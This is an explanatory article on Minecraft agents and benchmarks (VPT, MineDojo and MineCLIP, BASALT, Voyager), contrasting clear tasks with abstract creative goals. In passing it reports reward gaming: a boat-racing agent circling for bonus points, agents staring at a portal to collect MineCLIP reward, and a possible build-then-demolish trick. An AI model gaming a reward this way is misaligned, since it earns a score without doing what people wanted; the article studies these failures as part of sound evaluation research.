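# Minecraft agents that follow instructions: clear tasks versus abstract creative goals

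## Minecraft as a test for agents, and what makes an instruction clear or abstract

Minecraft is a video game in which players dig up a world of cubes and build with what they find. AI researchers have used it since at least 2016 to test agents: programs that observe the game and act in it until the job is finished or the time runs out. Since 2022, researchers have built many agents that take written instructions in the full game. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2023) noted in *Creative Agents* that the agents of that time could follow an instruction such as "harvest a stone" but not "build a sandstone palace". These two requests differ in several ways, some of which have little to do with how well an agent understands English.

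### The game

A Minecraft world is a landscape of blocks, each a metre wide, which the software generates from a random number when a new game starts. Grass, sand, wood and water are on the surface, and stone, lava and metal ores are below. A player breaks blocks, carries them off and puts them down elsewhere, one at a time. Players also craft tools, doors, furnaces and other items by combining materials according to fixed recipes. One material, redstone, carries a signal as a wire does, and people build working circuits from it.

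In survival mode, the player starts with nothing, has to eat, and meets monsters in the dark. A player who dies drops everything and starts again from a bed or from where the game began. In creative mode, the player has unlimited materials without collecting them, can fly, and is almost never harmed. The choice of mode matters a good deal for a test of building, because a survival player who wants a palace of several hundred blocks must first collect them and then find a way to climb to the roof.

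Survival items unlock one another in a fixed order, which players call the technology tree. A player can break a tree into logs by hand, turn the logs into planks and the planks into a crafting table, and use the table to make a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe breaks stone, a stone pickaxe breaks iron ore, a furnace turns the ore into iron, and only an iron pickaxe or better can mine diamonds. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, timed practised players as they made these items. The median player had a crafting table after 50 seconds, wooden tools after 1.2 minutes and stone tools after 2.3. A diamond pickaxe took more than 20 minutes, which fits the 20 to 30 minutes that, according to Scientific American, an expert needs just to find a diamond. Researchers can measure an agent's progress by the most advanced item it has obtained.

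Players don't have to climb the tree, though. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) write in *MINEDOJO* that Minecraft has "no specific reward to maximize and no fixed storyline". The one formal ending is the death of the Ender Dragon, a monster in a separate region called the End. To get there, a player needs materials from a second region, the Nether, and must find a portal in an underground stronghold. Killing the dragon opens an exit, and the credits roll when the player leaves through it, after which the game continues. Players can also ignore the dragon and spend a year building a cathedral without losing the game.

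### Two ways to play

Some agents play Minecraft as a person does, by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The VPT agent of Baker and colleagues received 20 frames a second and for each frame chose which keys to hold and how far to move the mouse. *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) describes a recent version of this interface with 20 buttons. The mouse turns the player's view, or moves the cursor when a menu is open. The agent in *GROW* (2026) receives only frames of 640 by 360 pixels, without coordinates or a list of nearby blocks, so it has to read even its own health from the image.

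This way of playing breaks every task into many small actions. To take one log from a tree directly in front of it, the VPT agent had to attack for 60 consecutive actions, or three seconds. An agent that pressed or released the button at random would succeed once in 2<sup>60</sup> attempts, about once in a billion billion.

Other agents write programs. Many of them use PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer*, an open-source JavaScript library that lets a program look up blocks, creatures, health and inventory, and order a player to dig, craft, place or attack without the agent having to aim. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes a typical program, which goes to certain coordinates and mines all the iron ore within 16 blocks. The agent reads the text that comes back, which may be an error message, and writes the next program.

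A Mineflayer program can also detect things that no player could see, because the game server sends each player's computer whole columns of the surrounding world, including buried blocks, and the program can search all of it. An agent told to get a diamond can therefore go straight to ore behind solid rock.

*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much hidden information helps agents by running the same language models with the same tools in the same worlds and changing only what the tools could read. When the tools could read everything loaded around the player, three mid-sized models (DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash) reached a diamond within an hour of game time in 76% to 94% of runs. When the tools could read only what had been in the player's line of sight or what the player had touched, the same models reached one in 32% to 40% of runs. The strongest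 of the study's six models reached 72% under this stricter rule, less than any of the three weaker models with the hidden information. Even the stricter rule let agents see in every direction at once and identify every block without error, which human players can't do.

Much of the agent's apparent skill at finding things may therefore come from the library. *MineNPC-Task* (2026) makes the same objection, that privileged access to hidden state makes an agent look more competent than it is, and Faldor and colleagues themselves say that playing from pixels remains much harder. Diamond scores for agents with this access don't show what agents playing from pixels could do, or vice versa.

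Hidden ore matters less to a builder. When Yi and colleagues had agents collect as many kinds of item as they could, access to loaded game state raised the number of items that depend on underground materials by 27% to 93%, while the number crafted from surface materials changed by between −5% and +20%. A builder gains precision from Mineflayer, because a program can specify the exact coordinate for a block, while a player with a mouse has to stand in the right spot and point at the right face of the neighbouring block.

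Some studies mix interfaces. In *Mine Odyssey*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their agents screenshots and let them move using game commands as well as the keyboard and mouse. They withheld the coordinates of the places the agents had to find.

### Policies and rewards

Researchers describe an agent of any of these kinds as a policy, written P(a|s,l), which is the probability that the agent takes action *a* when the game is in state *s* and the instruction is *l*. For example, if the agent is standing in front of a rock with a pickaxe in hand and *l* is "harvest a stone", a good policy gives pressing the attack button a high probability. If *l* is "build a sandstone palace", attacking the rock is probably a waste of time. Depending on the interface, an action may be a key press lasting a twentieth of a second or a whole program. The interface also determines how much of *s* the agent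 gets. A pixel agent has only the current picture and whatever it retains of earlier ones.

One way to produce a policy is behaviour cloning, which means training a model to copy recorded actions. The difficulty is that videos of people playing Minecraft show the screen but not the keys. Baker and colleagues paid players to record both, and with 1,962 hours of such play they trained a helper model to work out which keys and mouse movements lay behind a stretch of video. The helper could look at the frames after an action as well as those before it, which makes the guess much easier. They then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, and on those labels they trained the policy itself, by minimising

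−Σ<sub>t</sub> log π(a<sub>t</sub> | o<sub>1</sub>, …, o<sub>t</sub>).

Here π is the policy, *a<sub>t</sub>* is the action at moment *t*, and *o<sub>1</sub>* to *o<sub>t</sub>* are the frames up to that moment. The sum is small when the policy gives high probability to what the human players did. The formula has no *l*. The model did what people in such videos tend to do next, and nobody could give it a task, beyond some weak steering in early experiments.

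Reinforcement learning, the other common method, needs a reward function, which is a rule that scores what happens in the game. Training then adjusts the agent to raise that score. Baker and colleagues continued training their model with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. It then made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, the first time a computer agent had made one. The method worked because a few lines of code can check whether the inventory contains a pickaxe.

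Nobody knows how to write a reward rule for building a palace, so Zhang and colleagues leave out the usual reward when they define their agent's world. They define it by the possible states, the possible actions, the rule by which an action leads from one state to the next, and the distribution of starting states. A task is that world plus a sentence in ordinary language. Because no reward ranks the outcomes, the sentence has to express everything the person wanted.

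A reward is more than a test of success, and the two can come apart. Fan and colleagues attached to each of their *programmatic tasks* a function that reads the game's state and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. They wrote step-by-step rewards for only a few of these tasks, because good ones are laborious to make. Their *creative tasks* have neither. (The name has nothing to do with creative mode.)

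### Openness, checkability and length

Zhang and colleagues compare three instructions. The first, "harvest a stone", specifies the outcome completely, although an agent that starts empty-handed must still work out that it needs wood, then a table, then a pickaxe. The second, "build a snow golem, which stacks 2 snow blocks and 1 pumpkin", leaves the agent almost nothing to decide, even though it sounds like a building task. A correct stack turns into a living creature in the game, which confirms success.

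The request for a golem is still clear without the recipe. The agent may not know how to make one, but it can look up the answer. "Build a sandstone palace", by contrast, is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out details the agent must settle before it can act, such as how wide the palace is and whether it has towers, a courtyard or an upstairs. The agent can't look these up in a wiki, because the answers don't exist until somebody makes them up. Once the agent has settled them, it has hundreds of blocks to place.

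The palace is hard to build partly because the instruction is vague and partly because the palace is big, and an agent that fails might have failed just as badly with a full set of drawings. The literature tends not to separate these difficulties. Fan and colleagues call a task creative when it has no straightforward test of success. Zhang and colleagues use the same word for tasks whose wording leaves out much of what is wanted and whose results may be varied and complicated. These definitions often, but not always, cover the same tasks. It is safer to consider separately how much an instruction leaves open, whether code can check the result, and how many steps the work takes.

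| Instruction | What it leaves open | Can code check it? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest a stone | Almost nothing | Yes, from the inventory | Short |
| Kill the Ender Dragon | The route, not the result | Yes, from the server's log | Very long |
| Wire up lamps to light in a given pattern | The design of the circuit | Yes, by pressing the button | Medium to long |
| Collect as many kinds of item as possible | Which items, in what order | Yes, by counting | As long as time allows |
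| Find an ocean | Almost nothing | Yes, if somebody writes the test | Usually short |
| Make a pretty waterfall | What counts as pretty | No | Short |
| Build a sandstone palace | Nearly everything | No | Long |

Killing the dragon is the most obvious example of a long-horizon task, one with many dependent steps, that has a clear goal. A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents did it after 27 hours of play in a run published in October 2026, and one line in the server's log confirmed the kill. The waterfall is a short task with an abstract goal. A player can make one in seconds by emptying a bucket of water over a ledge, but people could disagree about whether it is pretty.

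A task with many possible solutions can still have an exact test. In *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build redstone circuits that light a number of lamps together or in a set sequence. Many layouts would work. A script presses the button and records only which lamps come on and when, not how the wiring looks. The task was still hard, and the best results, from models including GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in April 2026, levelled off at about 26%. Newer models have done better on other clear tasks. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the routes set by Cao and colleagues. Each route lists 2 to 12 named places to visit in order, and a program compares the player's position against each destination.

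A goal may lack a coded test even when one could be written. Fan and colleagues had no coded check for "find ocean", and used a model trained on Minecraft videos to estimate whether the agent had succeeded. A programmer could presumably have written a check, since the game records which areas are ocean. The palace is harder to test. Code could count the sandstone and check for a roof and a door, but a plain sandstone box would pass. Adding more checks would rule out some bad palaces, but would soon also rule out good ones that the programmer had not thought of.

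Here, a *clear instruction* specifies the outcome precisely enough for a program to check whether the agent reached it. Many different outcomes could satisfy an *abstract goal*, which leaves most of the details to the agent.

Suppose an agent gets the palace instruction and builds a low yellow heap. It may not have known how a palace differs from a shed. It may have had a decent idea of a palace but no workable plan, leaving its towers unsupported. It may have had a sound plan but fallen off the wall, run out of sandstone or placed a row of blocks one space too far to the left. Or it may have stopped too early, without noticing that the building had no entrance. These failures can all lead to the same low score, but they need very different remedies. Evaluating each agent and benchmark therefore requires finding where the failure occurred between the instruction and the finished result.

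## MineDojo and BASALT: the first benchmarks with creative tasks

When code can't check whether an agent has completed a task, a benchmark needs another way to score it. BASALT, a competition that first ran in 2021, paid people to watch videos of agents attempting four tasks. MineDojo, which Fan and colleagues released in 2022, had 1,560 creative tasks, too many for people to keep watching, so the team trained a model on YouTube videos to score them. The results below describe agents built between 2021 and 2023, not those of 2026.

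### MineDojo's task list

MineDojo consists of a version of Minecraft adapted for training agents, a list of tasks, and a large collection of videos, wiki pages and forum posts about the game. Fan and colleagues produced its 1,581 programmatic tasks by filling in templates. Survival tasks require the agent to stay alive, harvest tasks to obtain some material or object, tech tree tasks to craft better tools and armour, and combat tasks to fight a particular creature. Killing the Ender Dragon is a category of its own. Many of the tasks repeat a goal under different conditions. For example, getting wool with shears in hand and a sheep nearby is one task, and getting it with neither is another, harder one.

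MineDojo's creative tasks came from three sources. The team thought up 216 of them, including "build a haunted house with zombie inside" and "race by riding a pig". They took another 1,042 from YouTube tutorials. An annotator first accepted or rejected each video's title within seconds, without watching the video. If the title passed, an annotator watched the video and could reword its description into a goal, such as "grow cactus up to the sky". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, generated the remaining 302 from a few examples.

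Like a programmatic task, a creative task has a goal in English, some written guidance and a set of starting conditions, but it has no success test or reward. GPT-3 also wrote the guidance for some of the tasks, sometimes with mistakes. For example, its nine steps for making a gold pickaxe go from mining gold to having gold ingots without using a furnace.

### How MineCLIP scores a clip

Fan and colleagues trained MineCLIP to estimate how well a short video clip matches a sentence. People who record themselves playing Minecraft tend to talk about what they are doing, and YouTube provides timed transcripts. The team collected more than 730,000 of these videos, totalling 33 years of footage. They searched the transcripts for the names of creatures, blocks and items, and extracted 640,000 pairs, each with a clip of up to 16 seconds and the words spoken around that moment.

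One half of MineCLIP turns 16 frames of video into a list of 512 numbers. The other half does the same for a sentence, and the similarity *s* is high when the two lists are alike. Both halves started from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, and the team retrained only the last layers and added a small network to combine the frames. For a clip *v* and its own sentence *g*, training minimises (leaving out a scaling constant)

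−log [ e<sup>s(v,g)</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>s(v,g<sub>j</sub>)</sup> ],

where the sum runs over *g* and the sentences that belong to other clips. The fraction is the probability that the model would pick the right sentence out of the whole set. Nobody tells the model which clips show a success. It learns only which pictures tend to appear when people say certain words.

To use MineCLIP as a reward, the team gave it the agent's latest 16 frames, the goal (say "shear a sheep") and several wrong descriptions, such as "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". If *P* is the probability it assigns to the goal and *N* is the number of sentences, the reward is

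r = max(P − 1/N, 0).

With four sentences, guessing would give a probability of 0.25, so a *P* of 0.7 gives a reward of 0.45 and a *P* of 0.2 gives none. Agents trained on *P* alone, without the subtraction, never managed to hunt a cow, while agents trained on the full formula succeeded in 83.5% of attempts.

This reward worked for animals and monsters, which move, but not for things that stay still. An agent told to find a Nether portal could learn to stare at one without going in, because a good view of a portal earns reward in every frame. For such goals, MineDojo switched to rewarding the change in probability from one moment to the next, r<sub>t</sub> = P<sub>t</sub> − P<sub>t−1</sub>. These changes add up to the last probability minus the first over an attempt, so an agent that keeps staring earns no further reward.

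### What the agents learned to do

Fan and colleagues trained agents on 12 tasks, in three groups of four. The agents received the picture, their position and direction, and the types of the blocks immediately around them. They could move, look around, attack and use an item, but they couldn't craft. On the eight programmatic tasks, they also got a bonus when the game's state showed that they had succeeded. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs with 200 attempts each. It compares the team's hand-written rewards with whichever of two versions of MineCLIP did better overall.

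| Task | MineCLIP reward | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 48.3 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 52.3 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 41.9 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 87.5 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 49.8 |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6 | 13.6 |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Find a Nether portal (creative) | 37.4 | none |
| Find an ocean (creative) | 33.4 | none |
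| Dig a hole (creative) | 91.6 | none |
| Lay carpet (creative) | 97.6 | none |

Fan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between MineCLIP's reward and the hand-written one (p = 0.40) and called them comparable. That reading is generous, because eight tasks with results this noisy could hardly have revealed a difference, and the hand-written reward did far better with sheep. The advantage of MineCLIP is that nobody has to write a new reward for each task. It also clearly beat a reward given only on success, which left agents with success rates at or near zero on seven of the eight tasks.

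Results varied most between runs on the creative tasks. The 37.4% success rate for finding a portal has a standard deviation of 40.8 points across the three runs, so the agent mostly succeeded in some runs and mostly failed in others. A later agent, which learned all 12 tasks by imitating earlier successful attempts, found the portal 99.1% of the time and the ocean 95.1% of the time.

Although the reward accepts any sentence, the agent followed new instructions badly. After training on cows and sheep, the 12-task agent succeeded in 1.3% of attempts when told to "hunt a pig". Further training on pigs raised its success rate to 46.0%.

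None of the four creative tasks was a building task. Digging a hole and laying carpet take only a few actions each, and finding an ocean is a clear goal. Fan and colleagues explain that they classed it as creative because the simulator had no record of where such places were, and searching the whole world block by block would have taken too much computation. We can therefore learn very little about abstract goals from these success rates.

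### How far MineCLIP agreed with people

On the creative tasks, MineCLIP's scores were used both as the reward and to determine whether the agent had succeeded. An agent might learn to get high scores without doing the task, so the team checked MineCLIP's success labels against human ones. For each task, people picked out 100 successful attempts and 100 failed ones. The researchers averaged MineCLIP's scores over each attempt and counted the attempt as a success if the average was above a threshold.

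The researchers measured agreement by the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's "successes" that were real with the share of real successes it found. MineCLIP scored between 97.4 and 100 on the four tasks, where 100 is perfect agreement. Setting the threshold on the same 200 attempts raised the scores a little, but the model's judgments on holes and carpets still look trustworthy.

MineDojo then tested MineCLIP on harder activities, using 50 YouTube clips of each and a set of clips showing other things. MineCLIP scored 95.9 for riding a minecart, 91.4 for building a fence, 85.0 for a swimming pool, 78.7 for a farm and 63.7 for "build a house". If the two sets of clips were the same size, labelling every clip as house-building would have scored 66.7. Even a perfect score on these videos by human players would have shown only that MineCLIP could recognise house-building, not that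 it could tell a good house from a bad one.

A house is harder to judge than a hole. It has a back, an inside and perhaps an upstairs, and 16 frames can't show them all. The transcripts are also an unreliable sign of what players had finished, since a player may say "house" while laying the first row of planks or walking past a village house. Finally, MineCLIP's probability depends on which other sentences are on the list, so a plain wooden box can score high for "build a house" when the alternatives are sentences like "milk a cow".

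Averaging the similarity score over the whole attempt adds another problem, because a building should be judged as it stands at the end. An agent could spend most of its time in front of a promising wall, knock it down in the last seconds, and still have a decent average. A goal like "build an epic modern house with two floors and a swimming pool" also contains several requirements, and one similarity score can't show which of them the agent met.

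In *MCU*, a paper on a later benchmark called Minecraft Universe, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether MineCLIP could pick the better of two attempts at the same task. Experienced players compared pairs of recordings, and the researchers kept the 236 pairs with a clear winner. MineCLIP's F1 score was 73.0 on mining, 45.0 on building and 0.0 on exploring, and averaged 34.6 over five kinds of task. Guessing would score about 50 if the first and second recordings won equally often. The researchers were presenting their own judge, so they had a reason to make MineCLIP look worse. But a score for creative work has to rank attempts at the same task, which requires finer distinctions than telling a portal from an ocean.

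### The audit of the list

Zheng and colleagues also found many repeats among MineDojo's tasks. For example, creative task 699 is "make a nether portal" and creative task 1236 is "build a nether portal", both from YouTube. Building a portal is also an odd creative task, since a program could check for the portal's fixed kind of frame and whether it has visibly lit up, which shows that it works.

Their second complaint was that people couldn't solve many of the creative tasks either. They name three: a life-sized replica of your house, a transportation system for your city, and a working redstone calculator. "Not solvable" is too strong for the calculator, because players have built them. For the replica, a person can measure their house, but an agent doesn't have one, and the task includes no picture or plan. The agent can't make up the details, as it could for a sandstone palace, because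 it is supposed to copy a real house.

Zheng and colleagues also report that only the programmatic tasks, which have a clear reward, were executable in the benchmark. Fan and colleagues had run four creative tasks themselves, with MineCLIP as the reward, but for most of the 1,560 creative tasks, other researchers received a sentence describing a goal and no ready-made test they could run and score. The audit gives examples but no counts, so the number of usable creative tasks is unknown, though it is certainly well below 1,560.

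### BASALT's four tasks

BASALT stands for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) set out to encourage methods for teaching agents what people want through demonstrations or comparisons, without a predefined reward. They had seen coded rewards go wrong even in simple games. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly collecting bonus points instead of finishing the race.

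They chose four tasks for which they expected a reward to be hard to write:

- **Find a cave.** The agent starts on a plain and has three minutes to get inside a natural cave. It may not dig down to one.
- **Make a waterfall.** The agent starts in the mountains with a bucket of water. It has five minutes to build a beautiful waterfall, move to a good viewpoint and "take a picture" by ending the attempt.
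- **Build an animal pen.** The agent starts in a village with fences, gates and animal feed. It has five minutes to build a pen beside a house and lure in at least two animals of one kind, without harming the village.
- **Build a village house.** The agent starts in a village with building materials and has 12 minutes to build a new house in the local style and in a suitable place, again without harming the village. It must then give a short tour by turning so that the walls and roof are visible.

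Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, who ran the second competition in 2022, give these details in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023). The pen task is closer to a clear instruction than it looks, since most of its requirements are facts about fences and animals. The house task is more abstract, but much less so than building a sandstone palace. The agent can see what style to use from the neighbouring houses, and it doesn't have to gather the materials.

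The organisers supplied no reward function for these tasks, but entrants could use any technique that didn't extract extra data from the simulator. An organiser confirmed in the comments under *BASALT*, the launch post on the forum LessWrong, that this included hand-written rewards and rules. The organisers didn't expect these to perform well unless somebody spent a very large amount of time on them.

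BASALT entrants trained a separate agent for each task. They read the instruction themselves, so the agent never had to. BASALT results therefore don't measure whether an agent understands instructions.

### Judging by comparison

A human judge watched videos of two agents attempting the same task from the same starting point, and decided which had done better or called it a draw. The organisers converted these verdicts into ratings with TrueSkill, a system similar to the ratings used in chess. TrueSkill keeps an estimate of each agent's skill and of how uncertain that estimate is. A win raises the winner's estimate and lowers the loser's, and an agent with few matches behind it moves faster. To combine the four tasks, the organisers converted each rating *x* to

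(x − μ) / max(σ, 1),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratings on that task. Zero is therefore the average of whoever was in the comparison. The 1 stops tiny differences from counting for a lot when all the agents behave alike.

For the 2022 competition, the organisers recruited 65 judges through Amazon's crowd-work site. Judges had to pass a quiz on Minecraft and explain each choice in at least 100 characters. The organisers threw out 417 poor answers and kept 3,049. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), who released these judgments to other researchers in *BEDD*, put the cost at $14,849, or nearly five dollars for each answer kept. They suggested using the data to train automatic judges for quick feedback, but insisted that people make the final evaluation.

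Ratings based on comparisons also don't show how often an agent completed a task, because when both agents fail, the judge can only call a draw or choose the less bad attempt. The ratings depend on which agents competed, too. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, warn against comparing scores from different years, and the same caution applies to comparing the two halves of this table.

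| Year | Entrant | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | KAIROS | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 |
| 2021 | obsidian | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| 2021 | NotYourRL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| 2021 | Baseline | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| 2022 | GoUp | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| 2022 | UniTeam | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
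| 2022 | voggite | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| 2022 | Baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| 2022 | Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |
| 2022 | Human player 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| 2022 | Human player 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |

Both baselines used behaviour cloning on recordings of people doing the tasks. The 2022 baseline started from the pretrained VPT policy, which could already walk around and explore. The interface was also harder for agents that year. According to AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* (2022), crafting now required opening the inventory and using the mouse.

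In 2022 the two human players, both of them organisers, beat every agent on every task by a wide margin. Most agents couldn't even find a cave, which took demonstrators about a minute. The judges' answers to more detailed questions suggest that GoUp's agent was fairly good at getting to places where caves were likely, but often failed to find one. Milani and colleagues suspect that it didn't recognise caves when it saw them. The agent made waterfalls about as reliably as people did, but put them in worse places and took worse pictures, which a test that recorded only whether water was falling would not have measured.

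In 2021, the NotYourRL team also found that a model may judge clips accurately without being useful for training an agent. They trained a model to predict which of two clips was better, using automatic labels that always preferred human clips to the agent's and the agent's to random play. The model was right more than 80% of the time on all four tasks. But when the team used it as a reward, the agent's behaviour didn't visibly improve, so they left it out of their entry. The model may have learned to distinguish human play from a program's without learning much about the tasks themselves, such as finding a cave or building a pen.

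### The house

In 2021, the house scores of all 11 entries, including the baseline, lay between −0.12 and 0.18. Because the spread was so small, the formula divides by 1, so these are differences in the original TrueSkill points. A single rating typically had an uncertainty of about 0.7 points, so the judges had in effect found no difference between the best house-builder and the worst. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that entrants made little progress on this task.

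The recordings of human players suggest one reason. On average, players took 6.5 minutes to build a house, which is nearly 8,000 actions at 20 actions a second, and clicked the button that places blocks about 180 times. An agent that copies recorded actions has plenty of time to drift into a situation that no recording covers, and a block in the wrong place stays there until the agent notices it. Most of the 2022 agents never got as far as choosing a style. According to Milani and colleagues, they could all get around the world and differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently.

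GoUp was the exception, scoring 1.11 while no other team scored above 0.04. Its agent used a trained network to look for flat ground, and a script checked the spot and levelled it by digging or adding blocks. The agent then ran fixed sequences of actions that the team had written for pillars, walls and doors, and lined itself up using straight edges in the picture. Hand-written rules won the house task easily, but GoUp still scored more than a point below either human player, so the organiser who doubted that such rules would be enough was partly right.

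GoUp's programmers had already decided what a house consists of and in what order to build it, so the team's score is evidence of how well its agent places blocks, not of whether it can turn an abstract goal into a design. The judges did compare the houses' designs, looking at location, style, materials, appearance and stray blocks, and no agent beat the human players on any of these. They also assessed whether each player had harmed the village, and the agent that acted at random did well on this because it did almost nothing.

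## Voyager: an agent that writes programs and sets its own goals

GoUp's programmers worked out by hand how their agent should build a house. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, May 2023), GPT-4 wrote the agent's programs and also chose its tasks. The researchers gave the agent one standing goal, to "discover as many diverse things as possible", and left it to play. They didn't train GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, any further. The agent stored what it learned as text and code outside the model.

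### One task through the loop

Voyager gets its next task by prompting GPT-4, a step that Wang and colleagues call the automatic curriculum. The prompt lists the agent's inventory, equipment and position, the kinds of block within 32 blocks of it, and the tasks it has completed or failed so far. The team phased in further details, such as the time of day, as the agent completed more tasks. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, adds some questions and answers about the game. GPT-4 then has to propose one short task, such as "Craft 1 stone shovel", that is new to the agent but not too hard for it.

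A second call to GPT-4 writes a Mineflayer program for the task. Its prompt includes ready-made functions for common actions, such as mining, crafting, smelting and placing a block. The mining function can find any block of the right kind within 32 blocks, even if it is buried. The prompt includes the instruction "Do not cheat" alongside a rule against ever searching beyond that distance.

The first program often fails. In one of the paper's examples, the agent tried to make the shovel without enough sticks. Messages in the game's chat said the shovel needed two more sticks and the sticks two more planks. GPT-4 rewrote the program to count the planks and cut down a tree if there were too few. For other mistakes, the JavaScript interpreter returns an error message. When GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft, the error message identified the faulty line, and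 GPT-4 changed it to a wooden axe.

After each attempt, another GPT-4 call is given the task and a text description of the agent's state, and checks whether the agent has completed the task. If not, it suggests what to fix. For the shovel, it only has to find one in the inventory. After four failed attempts, the agent adds the task to its list of failures and gets a new one from the curriculum.

If the program works, the agent saves it in a *skill library*. GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the program, and an embedding model turns the description into a list of numbers, as MineCLIP does with a sentence. For a new task, GPT-3.5 suggests a general approach, and the agent looks up the five programs whose descriptions best match that suggestion and the latest feedback from the game. In a test of 309 lookups, the right program was among the five 96.5% of the time. The agent gives GPT-4 these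 programs when it writes the next one, and the new program can call them. For example, a saved program for smelting iron calls another program to make a furnace if the agent doesn't have one.

The standing goal leaves almost every decision to the agent, but the curriculum breaks it into clear instructions, and the agent can check that it has completed each one before starting the next. This works well for collecting things because no single item matters much, so an agent that can't find a cactus can go fishing instead.

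### Items, tools and distance

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three general methods for language-model agents, which they adapted to Minecraft. ReAct has the model reason in writing before it acts, Reflexion adds written reflection on mistakes, and AutoGPT splits a goal into subgoals. All three used GPT-4 and received the instruction "explore the world and get as many items as possible". Each method had three runs of up to 160 iterations, with one program written and run per iteration.

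Voyager obtained 63 different items on average, compared with about 19 for AutoGPT, 5 for Reflexion and 3 for ReAct. According to Wang and colleagues, ReAct and Reflexion did poorly because the goal was abstract and neither agent had a curriculum to break it into smaller tasks. Voyager also travelled 2.3 times as far as the other agents, which often stayed in one area.

The next table gives the average number of iterations each method needed to make its first tool of each material, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

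| Method | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 (3 of 3) | 11 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | 102 (1 of 3) |
| Voyager without its skill library | 7 (3 of 3) | 9 (3 of 3) | 29 (3 of 3) | None |
| AutoGPT | 92 (3 of 3) | 94 (3 of 3) | 135 (3 of 3) | None |
| Reflexion | None | None | None | None |
| ReAct | None | None | None | None |

Voyager's best-known result, that it reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster, comes from dividing AutoGPT's average of 92 prompting iterations by Voyager's 6. The AutoGPT average is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 72 over three runs. One AutoGPT run collected 11 items and no tools, so a single very slow run probably accounts for much of the gap. Even so, Voyager was clearly faster. Its diamond result is weaker evidence, since only one run reached diamond tools.

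To test whether the library was useful elsewhere, the team put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four tasks it had not done before: make a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword and a compass, and fill a bucket with lava. GPT-4 split each task into subgoals. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts, taking 18 to 21 iterations on average. Without the library, it still succeeded in 11 of 12 but took 26 to 36 iterations. AutoGPT failed every time on its own but succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts with Voyager's library. For these tasks, the library mainly saved time, and the rest of Voyager's loop did more to determine whether the agent succeeded.

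### Removing the parts

The team also removed or replaced one part of Voyager at a time and counted the items it found. Picking each task at random from 101 items that Voyager had obtained earlier cut the count by 93%. With random picks, the agent may have to make a diamond sword before it has a pickaxe, so this result mostly shows that the order of tasks matters. The researchers also tried their own list of ten steps towards a diamond. It did worse than the automatic curriculum, but a list that ends at a diamond is little help in finding 63 different items.

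Removing the self-check cut the count by 73%, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the check was the most important kind of feedback. But without it, the agent always spent four rounds on a task, even if the first program had worked. An agent that usually succeeds at once would complete only a quarter as many tasks that way, a drop of 75%. The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from GPT-4's advice and how much from knowing when to stop.

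Without the skill library, the agent kept up with the full version at first but found fewer new items later. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote its code as when GPT-3.5 did. Voyager's elaborate structure may have suited 2023 models in particular, since some agents in 2026 wrote their own programs for much longer tasks without its curriculum or skill library.

### Why the scores say little about building

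Voyager would score worse on all of these measures if it stopped to build a house than if it kept collecting items and moving. Building a house uses planks and many iterations, keeps the agent in one place, and adds nothing to the list of items unless the agent has to make something new for it.

Voyager's prompts also ruled out building. Under the curriculum prompt, GPT-4 could not propose a shelter, even at night, and "All the placing, building, planting, and trading tasks should be avoided." This excluded even placing four torches. The stated reason was that such tasks need visual confirmation, and the version of GPT-4 available to the team could read only text. The prompt for GPT-3.5's questions also excluded building, on the grounds that it was too hard for the agent.

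The self-check was given the exact contents of the inventory, but for the surroundings it had only a list of nearby block types, without their positions. A house made of oak planks and a heap of oak planks would produce the same list. The check wasn't always reliable for other tasks, either. One of the worked examples in its prompt accepts "Plant 1 wheat seed" as complete because there is farmland and wheat nearby, which would also be true if the agent were standing next to a village farm.

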